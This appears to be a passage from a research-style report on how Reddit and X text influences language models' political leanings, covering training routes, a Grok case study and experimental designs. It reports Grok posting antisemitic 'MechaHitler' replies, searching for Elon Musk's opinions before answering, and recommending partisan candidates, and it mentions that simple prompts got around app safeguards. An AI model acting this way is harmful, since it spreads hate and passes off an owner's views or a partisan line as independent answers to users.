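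The size of the effect depends on the political text from everywhere else. Let $s$ be the platform's share of the partisan text that bears on a question. If a fraction $\ell_p$ of the platform's partisan text leans left, compared with $\ell_0$ of the rest, the left-leaning fraction overall is

$$\ell = (1-s)\,\ell_0 + s\,\ell_p .$$

In Dolma 3, about 64 percent of the partisan documents lean left, which gives a rough value for $\ell_0$. The table assumes that 75 percent of Reddit's partisan text leans left and 45 percent of X's does. Both figures are invented for illustration. The 28 percent figure is the earlier estimate of Reddit's share of the conversation in Dolma.

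| Platform added | Platform's share of the partisan text | Left-leaning share overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64% |
| Reddit | 10% | 65% |
| Reddit | 28% | 67% |
| X | 10% | 62% |
| X | 28% | 59% |

On these assumptions, the text leans left with or without Reddit, and adding X makes it only slightly less so. X would have to supply about 74 percent of the relevant text to balance it. That could happen in a narrow context, such as a prompt that looks exactly like a thread on X, but it is unlikely across ordinary questions. The calculation would underestimate a platform's effect if a model exaggerated small differences in its training text instead of reproducing them.

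The claim about X also depends on when people wrote the posts. Törnberg found that Democrats dominated political posting on Twitter in 2020, so an archive from that period could push a model left, while posts from 2024 might push it slightly right.

Reddit probably contributes some of the left-leaning text in some corpora, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it is the main reason models lean left. The evidence that X makes models lean right is even weaker. None of the political experiments described here trained a model on a representative sample of either platform. Grok's answers about elections cannot settle the question, because its post-training, instructions and live search also affect what it writes.

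## Post-training, instructions and live search, with Grok as the case

Text from a social platform can affect a chatbot's answer in four ways. Developers can use it in pretraining or post-training, both of which adjust the model's parameters, or internal numbers. Standing instructions can specify how the model should treat the platform's posts, and a search tool can fetch posts while the model is answering. All four apply to Grok, the chatbot that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) runs on X, so Grok is a good example of how they combine but a poor test of what training on X alone does to a model.

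### The four routes

A model pretrained on a platform's posts learns what the platform's users tend to write. SpaceXAI confirms that it trains Grok on X posts but does not say what share of the training data they make up.

In post-training, developers can use posts as example answers or votes as ratings. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023) contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit replies and marks the one with the higher score as the better answer. Ratings can also come from paid workers. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI had told such workers, in its training documents, to look out for "woke ideology". An instruction like that could affect Grok's politics regardless of what X's users had written.

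The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation. It can change a chatbot's replies even if it contains no posts from the platform. In May 2025 Grok answered unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

With live search, the model writes a query, a program returns posts or web pages, and the model reads them before it answers. X users can also mention Grok in a thread, and it then reads posts from the thread without having to search for them.

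Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $s$ the system prompt, $r$ the search results and $q$ the user's message together with any thread around it. The model draws its answer $y$ from the distribution

$$p_\theta(y \mid s, r, q).$$

Switching off search removes only $r$, and a new system prompt replaces $s$. Neither changes $\theta$, which holds what the model learned in pretraining and post-training.

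| Route | If the developer switches off search | If the developer changes the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Remains | Remains, but may be hidden |
| Post-training | Remains | Remains, but may be hidden |
| System prompt | Remains | Changes |
| Retrieved posts | Disappear | Remain, though the model may search for different ones |

The routes also affect each other. Because the model writes its own search queries, the results in $r$ depend on both $\theta$ and $s$. A model with a political leaning could search for one-sided sources and then summarise them faithfully.

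### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's published instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI added instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" and to assume that some information from the media was biased. Fortune (2025) reports that users complained Grok had moved to the right. Grok had replied to one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

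On 8 July Grok began to post antisemitic replies on X. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting. xAI paused its replies that evening and published an explanation a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. According to xAI, an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible. These included a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to understand a post's tone and language and reflect them, and a request for engaging, humanlike replies.

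On this account, the extremist language came from the threads Grok was answering, and the instructions told Grok to match it. Switching off search would not have helped, because the posts were already in those threads.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Experiments of this kind can show that Grok would have behaved better without certain lines, but many models could receive the same lines without praising Hitler. Grok must have learned to write such replies during training, and its post-training did not stop it. xAI also gave no figures from its experiments. Czopek concludes that both how xAI had told Grok to respond and the material Grok draws on probably played a role.

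### Models that exaggerate the users they imitate

A controlled experiment gives some support to the idea that posts in the prompt can make a model more hostile. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), by Jacopo Nudo and colleagues, used 21 million interactions on X from the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers selected 1,186 users and had models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families reply to political tweets as each user. One version of the prompt gave only minimal information about the user's politics, while the other included the user's recent tweets. The researchers could then compare each model's replies with what the same users had written.

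Adding the tweets made the replies more consistent with the user's politics, but also more polarised, more heavily stylised and more toxic. The models amplified the most noticeable traits in the tweets beyond their level in the users' real replies. For example, if three of someone's ten tweets contained a hashtag, a model might put one in every reply.

This differs from learning a platform's average behaviour in pretraining, because the parameters stayed fixed and only the prompt changed. It is also compatible with Pagan and colleagues' finding that a person's earlier replies make an imitation harder to detect, because a reply can be closer to a person's writing in most respects and still overdo the insults. But the experiment had models impersonate politically active people, so it doesn't show that an assistant answering in its own voice would similarly exaggerate a thread.

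### Grok 4 searches for Elon Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering a contested question. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on the first attempt, as Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes. Asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

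AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behaviour with a question about colonising Mars. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches in response to questions about abortion, free speech and immigration, but none when someone asked about the best type of mango.

The system prompt and search tool instructions that Willison obtained contained no instruction to follow Musk and did not mention him. The prompt did include an instruction to find sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that the model used Musk's opinion as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, saying that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI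 or Musk had said.

If this is right, Grok's habit of consulting Musk came from training, but it got the opinion from live search. Someone who saw only the final answer could easily have attributed that opinion to the X posts in Grok's pretraining text.

Grok's response depended on the wording of the question. When Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments, ignoring the request for one word. The results also varied between attempts. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's, then answered "Palestine". These single conversations show that the behaviour occurred, but not how often.

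xAI's first remedy was a new line in the system prompt. It said that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder notes that xAI had also promised a fix to the underlying model, which suggests that the company did not regard the instruction as a complete solution.

Search also brought the antisemitic episode back into Grok's answers. Grok 4 has no surname, so when someone asked for one, it searched the internet, found the viral "MechaHitler" joke and gave that as its name. Posts about a chatbot can thus affect its answers within days, without retraining.

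### Picking candidates in 479 races

On 21 October, before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, a research team called Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in each of 479 races for Congress and governor. Tapan Parikh, a Cornell University professor, worked on the study. The researchers asked each model three times per race, through its API and with web search on. The prompt contained only the name of the race and instructions to choose one candidate and not to hedge or merely list both sides.

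The best-known results are that Grok chose Republicans 92 percent of the time and GPT chose Democrats 97 percent of the time. The Grok figure is a share of the answers that named a Democrat or a Republican, though headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) present it as a share of races. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, worked out the counts from Convovo's published data. The figures for independents and other candidates are the total minus the other three kinds of answer.

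| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 (66%) | 29 (2%) |
| Democrat | 86 (6%) | 1,082 (75%) |
| Declined to choose | 375 (26%) | 313 (22%) |
| Independent or other | 24 (2%) | 13 (1%) |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Both models declined to choose in more than a fifth of their answers, despite the instruction not to hedge. They agreed in fewer than one race in ten, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

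Grok and GPT also drew on different sources. Grok used X in 41 percent of answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. It also used non-partisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mainly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Search therefore brought social media posts into both models' answers.

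X cannot fully explain Grok's choices. Grok named a Republican in 66 percent of its answers, and X was among the sources in 41 percent. Even if every answer that used X named a Republican, at least a quarter of Grok's answers must have named one without using X. The 41 percent figure also does not indicate whose posts Grok read or whether they changed its choice.

### The same races without search

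Convovo also tested 30 races with search switched off. GPT named the Democrat in 24, the Republican in one, and declined in five. Grok declined in 27 and named the Democrat in the other three. Begeek quotes Parikh as interpreting this to mean that GPT's choice is already largely in its parameters, while Grok's depends mostly on what it searches for and which sources it finds.

The evidence for the first half is good. Without search, GPT chose the Democrat in 24 of the 25 races where it made a choice (96 percent), almost the same share as with search. The Reddit posts and news articles it normally retrieves were evidently not necessary for the preference. But the model's parameters reflect both pretraining and post-training, and the test cannot separate their effects.

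The second half is less certain. The result shows that Grok usually needed search before it would choose a candidate at all, but not that the search results determined which party it favoured. A refusal does not reveal which candidate a model would have chosen, and three answers are far too few to show that Grok leans towards Democrats without search.

Grok also generated its own search queries. Begeek reports that it searched more often about immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT searched more often about health care and abortion. A preference in the model's parameters could therefore affect the answer through the queries, even if the model followed its sources closely.

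A larger test confirmed that Grok rarely chose a candidate without search. For all 479 races, the researchers switched off search and listed the candidates' names and parties in the question. Grok declined all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. 林 points out that this test changed both the access to search and the information in the question, so search may not account for the whole difference from the main test.

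Grok's preference for Republicans may also come partly from hidden instructions. Convovo's researchers supplied no system prompt, yet every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens, or roughly a thousand words, that they could neither read nor remove. The hidden text may only explain how to use the search tool, or it may contain instructions about politics. Until someone can read it, no one can tell from the study how much of the preference comes from the model and how much from its instructions.

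### Why the form of the question matters

OpenAI objected that the test does not represent what people experience in ChatGPT, which it says is objective by default. The consumer apps do behave differently. GPT-6.1 Sol named a candidate from one of the two main parties in 77 percent of its answers to Convovo, but ChatGPT and the Grok app both declined to answer Convovo's question. In a separate test reported in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), judges found an outright endorsement in 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

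OpenAI's objection works well against the claim that ChatGPT routinely tells people to vote for Democrats, but less well against the claim that the underlying model prefers them. Parikh said that simple prompts could get around the apps' safeguards and that the recommendations were then similar. Developers also build their own products on the API, where the ChatGPT app's safeguards may not apply.

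A forced choice exaggerates the strength of a preference, though. Suppose a model rates every Democrat 51 out of 100 and every Republican 49. If it must name the better candidate, it will choose the Democrat 100 percent of the time. A model that rates them 90 and 10 will make the same choices. The 97 percent therefore measures how consistently GPT favoured one party, but is little evidence of how strongly it did so.

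Open-ended questions gave a different result. For the 18 days up to the election, *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) asked five AI models one simple question about each of the 35 Senate races, leaving each model to decide what a voter needed to know. It collected more than 15,750 answers. Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote, and the news outlet it used most was the *New York Times*. This contrasts with the conservative voter guides in Convovo's test. Asking for a recommendation may lead Grok to sites that recommend candidates, many of which are partisan, while asking for information may lead it to the news.

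Brookings compared seven chatbots using political quizzes, which score a model's position on each of many issues and add up the results. A model can therefore score near the centre by strongly favouring one side on some issues and the other side on others. An answer that endorses nobody can also favour one side because, as Vivek notes in Digital Trends, a chatbot has to select which arguments to include and which values to emphasise.

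Results for Grok have also varied over time. In November 2025 the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok recommended Democrats when users uploaded sample ballots from Virginia and sided with California's Democratic governor on a ballot measure. These were a few screenshots from a partisan source, so they are not comparable with Convovo's 1,437 answers. Still, they are some evidence against the claim that training on X is enough to make a model recommend Republicans.

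### What post-training changes

An early attempt to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training compared models' answers across languages. In *Identifying the Sources of Ideological Bias in GPT Models through Linguistic Variation in Output* (2024), Christina Walker and Joan Timoneda asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about politically sensitive subjects, including abortion. They reasoned that most Polish text comes from a relatively conservative society and most Swedish text from a liberal one. A gap between a model's answers in the two languages would therefore point to the training text, while a shift in both languages from one model to the next would point to OpenAI's later filtering of the model's behaviour.

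Walker and Timoneda found that GPT's answers were more conservative in Polish than in Swedish. This gap persisted in GPT-4, although GPT-4 was more liberal overall. They conclude that filtering adds its own bias without removing the one from the training text.

The language gap is the more convincing result, because it comes from comparing answers from the same model. The overall shift is harder to interpret, since GPT-4 was a new model and OpenAI may also have changed its pretraining text. Both models are now obsolete, but the study is still a useful example of how a bias from pretraining can remain after post-training adds a different one.

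Open models can be studied more directly, by saving copies during training and asking each the same questions. Mehar Bhatia and colleagues did this with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models in *Value Drifts* (2025). The models' stances mostly formed during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the preference training that followed rarely changed them much. One likely reason is that the preferred and rejected answers in common preference datasets usually express similar values. When the researchers built a dataset in which those values clearly differed, preference training did change the models' stances, by an amount that depended on the training method.

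This suggests that a small set of example answers can affect an assistant's politics more than a much larger number of ratings. That makes the ratio Ceron and colleagues found in OLMo 3's example answers somewhat more important, with six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

Ratings can introduce a political leaning even when nobody rates political opinions. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones. These models tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. Existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, showed the same bias, and it was stronger in larger models. A developer trying only to make a model more accurate could therefore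 also move it to the left.

The effect of post-training on Grok is unknown. Bladon and Bent found that clear national preferences often appeared only after post-training, so a political leaning in Grok's answers with search off would not by itself show that X's posts caused it. Either X's posts or xAI's guidance to its raters could push Grok to the right, and the finished model's answers would look much the same.

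## How to measure what came from the platform

The most direct way to isolate a platform's effect would be to train several models that are identical except for the source of their conversational text. Outsiders who cannot retrain a model can only study the effect indirectly, by looking for traces of the platform in the model's output, tokenizer or training documents.

### The matched-platform experiment

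The experiment needs five groups of models, called arms, that all train on the same web pages, books and code. Four arms also train on conversation, each from a different source: Reddit, X, independent forums, or an equal mixture of the three. The fifth, a token-matched control, trains on the same amount of extra web text instead. In a 100-billion-token corpus with 3 percent conversation, about Reddit's share of Dolma, the arms would have 97 billion tokens in common and differ in the other 3 billion.

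Let $\bar Y_p(w)$ be the average test score of the models that trained on platform $p$ with mixture weight $w$, and $\bar Y_0$ the control's average. The effect of the platform at that dose is

$$\Delta_p(w) = \bar Y_p(w) - \bar Y_0 .$$

The subtraction removes whatever the models have in common, including any leaning in the shared text. Training with several doses of platform text, such as 1, 3 and 10 percent, would show whether the effect grows with the dose. An effect that appears only at the middle dose is more likely to be chance. The balanced arm tests whether platforms offset each other. If their effects add up, the balanced arm should score about the average of the three single-platform arms.

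The researchers would have to match the conversations on topic, date and length. Dates matter because vocabulary on social platforms changes quickly. *SMILE* (Bashlovkina, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) compared posts from Twitter and Reddit with ordinary web text from the same five months of 2020. The mix of words changed about twice as much from month to month in the posts as in the web text.

The technical settings also have to be the same in every arm. Bashlovkina and colleagues found that a tokenizer built on social media text raised the average score on social media tasks by 1.8 points for a model trained only on web pages. Training on social media text with an ordinary tokenizer raised it by 2.8 points. If each arm had its own tokenizer, part of the apparent platform effect could come from the tokenizer. The arms should also store threads in the same format, since Soldaini and colleagues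 found that the format affects results.

Matching on length changes what the experiment measures. Brevity is part of how people write on X, so keeping only posts of 40 to 60 tokens removes much of what makes X distinctive. A developer deciding whether to buy a platform's archive needs to know the effect of posts at their natural lengths, but testing whether people on X discuss the same subject differently requires matching. It would be best to run both versions.

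### The closest existing experiments

No published study appears to have done all this. Bashlovkina and colleagues came closest. They used a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a type of model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text. They trained separate models on equal amounts of text posted in 2022 on Twitter, Reddit and Facebook, and one on a mixture of platforms. They then fine-tuned each model on eleven tasks, such as recognising emotions, irony or abuse. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

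| Training text | Twitter tasks | Reddit tasks | Toxic news comments | Yelp reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 67.66 | 40.44 | 75.12 | 97.69 | 70.2 |
| Twitter | 68.12 | 39.89 | 75.02 | 97.42 | 70.1 |
| Reddit | 66.80 | 40.05 | 75.04 | 97.87 | 69.9 |
| Facebook | 66.23 | 40.35 | 74.99 | 97.40 | 69.7 |

The platform made little difference overall. The Twitter model did best on Twitter tasks, 1.3 points ahead of the Reddit model, but the Reddit model scored slightly below the Facebook model on Reddit tasks. These scores measure how well a model understands posts, not which attitudes it has picked up. One of the Twitter tasks concerns stance, but the model has to identify the stance of somebody else's tweet. The researchers also did not match the topics or lengths of the posts.

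In *Incivility and Rigidity*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on replies to members of the US Congress on Twitter, on posts from r/ChangeMyView, or on both. They then had each version write political arguments. The Twitter version's arguments had lower average Perspective scores than the Reddit version's for respect (0.35 compared with 0.52) and slightly lower ones for toxicity (0.18 compared with 0.21). However, Churina and Jaidka describe the Twitter version as the most toxic in their more detailed analysis.

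That experiment does measure how a model writes, but it compares an angry part of Twitter with one of Reddit's most carefully moderated boards. The Reddit posts were also about five times as long. The difference in respectfulness could come from the platform, the moderation, the length of the posts or the fact that people were addressing politicians.

*The Dialogue Dodecathlon* (2019) compared models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Average perplexity across 12 dialogue tasks was 17.1 for a model first trained on Reddit, 35.6 for one first trained on Twitter and 49.5 for one with no earlier training. Training on Reddit first evidently helped with those tasks, but the comparison did not measure attitudes or politics.

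Other experiments have used parts of this design. Xing and colleagues used several doses and a control with the same number of tokens, but only with tweets. Myntti and colleagues gave each register the same number of tokens, and Feng and colleagues started every partisan version from the same model.

### Separating topics from the way people discuss them

Two platforms can differ because their users discuss different topics or because they discuss the same topics differently. Let $m_{Aj}$ be the share of platform $A$'s comments that concern topic $j$, and $t_{Aj}$ the percentage of those comments that are toxic. With bars for the average of the two platforms, the difference in their overall rates is

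$$t_A - t_B = \sum_j (m_{Aj}-m_{Bj})\,\bar t_j \;+\; \sum_j \bar m_j\,(t_{Aj}-t_{Bj}).$$

The first sum is the part due to the mix of topics, and the second is the difference within topics.

Avalle and colleagues found toxicity rates for news of 9 percent on Reddit and 7 percent on Twitter, and for vaccines of 4 percent on Reddit and 8 percent on Twitter. Suppose a Reddit corpus is 80 percent news and 20 percent vaccines, while a Twitter corpus is 30 percent news and 70 percent vaccines. The overall rates are then 8.0 percent for Reddit and 7.7 percent for Twitter. The topic mix makes the Reddit corpus more toxic by 1.0 point ($0.5 \times 8 - 0.5 \times 6 = 1.0$), but the difference within topics makes it less toxic by 0.7 points ($0.55 \times 2 - 0.45 \times 4 = -0.7$), which leaves a gap of only 0.3 points.

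This calculation describes the text, and a model trained on that text may not respond in proportion, so the researchers would need an experiment to split the effect on the models. They could add an arm trained on Reddit comments selected to match X's mix of topics. The difference between the ordinary Reddit arm and the matched arm is the effect of topic mix, and the difference between the matched arm and the X arm is the effect of how people discuss the same topics. Reweighting X to match Reddit's topics instead could give a somewhat different split, since the effect of a topic may depend on the platform.

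Topic labels also have to be narrow enough. "Politics" could mean local bus timetables on one platform and abortion on another, and some of that difference in topic would then be mistaken for a difference in manner.

### How many models to train

Two models trained on the same text will score differently because of the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the documents. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 1.5 points on a political scale, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 2 points between two arms. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent significance level, the number of runs per arm is about

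$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 1.5^2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2}{2^2} \approx 8.8,$$

or 9 in practice. This is a normal approximation; allowing for the fact that the researchers must estimate the standard deviation from few runs raises it to about 10. A 1-point effect would need 36 runs per arm. Four comparisons with the control give chance four opportunities to produce a false result, and a simple correction for this raises the number from 9 to 13.

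With 9 runs per arm, four kinds of conversation, three doses and one shared control, the experiment would require 117 models. That is feasible only with small models, or with continual pretraining of an existing one. Bashlovkina and colleagues found that continual pretraining gave about four fifths of the benefit of training on social media text from the start, while using half as much of that text. But continual pretraining puts all the platform text at the end of training, where its effects may be stronger than they would be in an ordinary corpus.

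Asking each model more questions is no substitute for training more models. If $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma_a$ the standard deviation between answers from one model, and $k$ the number of independent answers, the variance of an arm's average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_r^2 + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{k}\right).$$

A million answers would make the second term negligible and leave the first unchanged. Most experiments on platform text have trained only one or two models per condition, too few to estimate $\sigma_r$ well. Bashlovkina and colleagues fine-tuned their main model 12 times, but always from the same pretrained model, so their standard deviation of 0.14 points for the overall score leaves out variation in pretraining. Xing and colleagues calculated their effect sizes from the variation between four different models, not between seeds.

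Each run should also use a fresh sample of the platform's text. Otherwise a few unusual threads could influence all nine models, and the result would apply to that sample rather than to the platform.

### Tests of political leaning

The most widely used test is the Political Compass, which Feng and colleagues gave to their partisan models. It was designed for the public, and *The Hidden Bias* (2025) notes that nobody has validated it scientifically and that its scoring rules are unpublished. Only 18 of its 62 statements count towards the economic score, according to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), so a few changed answers can noticeably shift a model's score.

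In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed how much the result depends on the prompt. They gave ten assistants the statements and the four permitted answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Five of the ten gave at most one valid answer. Most invalid answers included a statement that an AI has no opinions. Earlier studies had usually forced a choice, so the researchers tried this too, with instructions as extreme as "or I will lose my job". This made some models more compliant and others less.

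Small changes in wording had large effects. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's scores on the same test in 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. When asked to write a blog post or an opinion piece instead of choosing an answer, it switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and never switched the other way.

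Those models are old, but the problem persists. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight open-weight models in 14 languages and found that language, wording and answer format still affected the score. It concludes that running the test once is unreliable and recommends averaging scores over many versions of it.

It is reasonable to keep the test as one measure among several. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that different questionnaires place models on the same side, and *MillStone* (2025) cites a study in which large models were about as consistent across paraphrases as people, and sometimes more so. The test can also be less accurate in the matched-platform experiment, because the experiment compares arms. If a questionnaire places every model two points too far left, the error cancels out in the comparison.

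An error that differs between arms would bias the comparison. Suppose conversation from one platform made a model more likely to agree with any statement. If most of the economic statements took a right-wing position, the model would appear to have moved right. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that multiple-choice tests can have this agreement bias, so it adds open-ended questions.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests models with writing requests instead of questionnaires. It combines 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", with 212 issues, both taken from people's real conversations with chatbots. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative phrasing, which makes about 2.5 million prompts. Llama 3.1 70B classified the stance of each response on a five-point scale. It often confused "only in favour" with "mostly in favour", but almost never mistook support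 for opposition.

All eight models tested took a consistent stance on at least 70 percent of the issues, even with neutral phrasing. A consistent stance could be neutral, and few people would want a model to be neutral on subjects such as domestic violence. On 20 issues with suitable polling, every model was closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters.

Templates can distort the result too. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared them with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from real examples. People judged Claude's prompts about as realistic as real ones and the templates less so. For neutral requests, the templates overstated a model's leaning in the direction suggested by the phrase in the slot. The study covered only six topics and two models, but it is a good reason not to rely on templates alone.

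An experiment that uses requests for essays may also miss much of a platform's influence, because casual questions are more like the platform's conversations. Chalkidis added requests for information and opinions, which would suit the experiment better.

Researchers also compare models with people by asking a model the same questions as a national opinion survey and measuring how close its answers are to those of Democrats, older people or any other group. But these surveys are also multiple choice, so they have the same problems of forced answers and agreement bias. A closer match may mean only that the model's answers became more varied.

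### Tests of stance and register

The usual protection against agreement bias is to ask about the same policy in opposite ways. A model that agrees with both "Childcare should be free" and "Parents should pay for childcare" shows a tendency to agree, and its two answers cancel out. Ceron and colleagues used six versions of every statement: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They combined each version with each of 12 instructions and drew 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

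An average near zero can mean that a model's answers are neutral or that half support the policy and half oppose it, so researchers also need to report the spread of the answers. Negations also test reading comprehension, so a small model that misses the word "not" will appear inconsistent even if it learned a clear attitude from the training text.

Counting features of register, such as contractions or second-person pronouns per thousand words, makes it easy to see what changed. These counts are unreliable for short answers, because a single "I" in a ten-word reply is a rate of 100 per thousand. Researchers should pool many answers, use the same questions for every arm, and check whether the feature-counting software handles slang and misspellings.

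Researchers could train a classifier to identify whether human-written text came from Reddit, X or a forum, then apply it to the models' answers. It can detect habits that nobody thought to count, but it may rely on topics, hashtags or layout instead of the way people write. The classifier that Myntti and colleagues used identifies broader registers, including forum discussion. It can assign several labels to a text or none, so it suits answers that combine advice with chat.

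*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) shows how to check whether a classifier relies on layout. The paper's classifier correctly identified whether a text came from C4 or FineWeb, two cleaned web collections, 87 percent of the time. Removing line breaks, lists and similar formatting lowered its accuracy to 72 percent. A simpler classifier that used only word counts was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

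Toxicity scores need the same care, since classifiers make different mistakes with different groups' language.

### Prompts for base models and assistants

A base model given the prompt "What is your opinion on rent control?" may write another survey question instead of an answer. To get an opinion, researchers should give it the beginning of a text in which an opinion would naturally come next, such as a comment that starts "I think rent control". They should include some openings with no sign of a platform and some that look like threads from Reddit or X, because a model that has learned to recognise X might write like X users only when the opening looks like a thread from X.

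An assistant expects a message from a user and may decline to give an opinion, so it is tested with a different prompt from the base model. A difference between their scores could therefore come from either the prompt or post-training. Comparing each arm with the control at the same stage avoids this problem and measures the platform's effect at that stage. If Reddit's effect is clear in the base models but absent in the assistants, post-training has probably removed or hidden it.

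Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, offer a measure that works on both without a prompt. They calculated how well models predict the manifestos and speeches of different parties. For a text $t$ with $C(t)$ characters, the number of bits per character is

$$\text{BPC}(t) = -\frac{1}{C(t)}\log_2 P(t),$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. A lower number means that the model finds the text more predictable. Longer texts are easier to predict, so they compared parties on texts of similar length.

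Lerner and Yvon ranked five families of parties by how predictable their manifestos were in ten languages, with 4 points for first place and 0 for last. Equal treatment would give each family an average of 2. Social-democratic parties averaged between 3.0 and 3.3 across the ten models, and nationalist parties between 0.4 and 0.8. The perplexities of base models and the assistants built from them were almost perfectly correlated, and Lerner and Yvon conclude that the pattern comes from pretraining.

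A model can predict a party's text well without agreeing with it. Some parties may also use more formulaic language, which is easier for any model to predict. The matched-platform experiment removes much of this second problem because every arm would score the same texts. If the X arm predicted nationalist speeches better than the control did but showed no such gain on other parties' speeches, the style of the speeches alone could not explain the difference. The difference would have to come from the training text or from chance, and it would still be evidence of familiarity with nationalist speeches rather than support for their views.

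Lerner and Yvon also cite a 2026 study by Labat and colleagues, who found that base models' survey answers varied too much with the wording of the questions to show a leaning. But Ceron and colleagues obtained stances from base models by averaging thousands of answers, so the difficulty may depend partly on how many versions of a question researchers use.

### Recognising a source in a model's output

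When a developer keeps a model's training data secret, a classifier may be able to identify the sources from the model's output. Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model to recognise which of three web collections a text came from. They then used it to classify text from three base models, each trained on one of those collections. They prompted the base models with a single token so that the content came from the model rather than from a question.

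The classifier identified the right collection for 89.15 percent of the generated texts and 89.76 percent of the original documents. The models' output therefore still showed differences in how developers had cleaned the web pages.

Mansour and Heckel also estimated mixture weights by generating 2,048 texts from each of two models with known training data and counting how many the classifier assigned to each source. The estimates were close for most sources, though the classifier confused C4 with the Common Crawl pages it came from. The classifier assigned almost no texts to Stack Exchange when the model had not trained on it, which is encouraging for attempts to detect a forum.

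A platform with a small share would be harder to measure. If 3 percent of a model's output resembled Reddit, that would be about 61 of 2,048 texts, and the margin of sampling error would be about 0.7 percentage points. If the classifier also mistook 1 percent of all other texts for Reddit, the estimate would rise by almost one point. Researchers can correct for such errors only if the classifier makes them as often on generated text as on the human text they used to test it.

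The classifier can assign text only to the sources it was trained on, so it might label text from an unfamiliar forum as "Reddit". Mansour and Heckel add that the method performs poorly on datasets that contain the same sources in different proportions, as many commercial training corpora do.

Assistants are another problem because they respond to a single-token prompt with something like an offer of help. The researchers therefore gave assistants ordinary prompts and compared their answers with each other. This comparison can suggest that one model was trained on another's answers, but it does not show how much of the pretraining data came from each source.

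### What a tokenizer can reveal

Many developers publish a model's tokenizer so that customers can estimate costs, even when they keep the training data secret. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the tokenizer to estimate the mixture of text it was trained on. Most tokenizers, like GPT-2's, include an ordered list of merges. Each merge joined the pair of tokens that was most frequent at that step.

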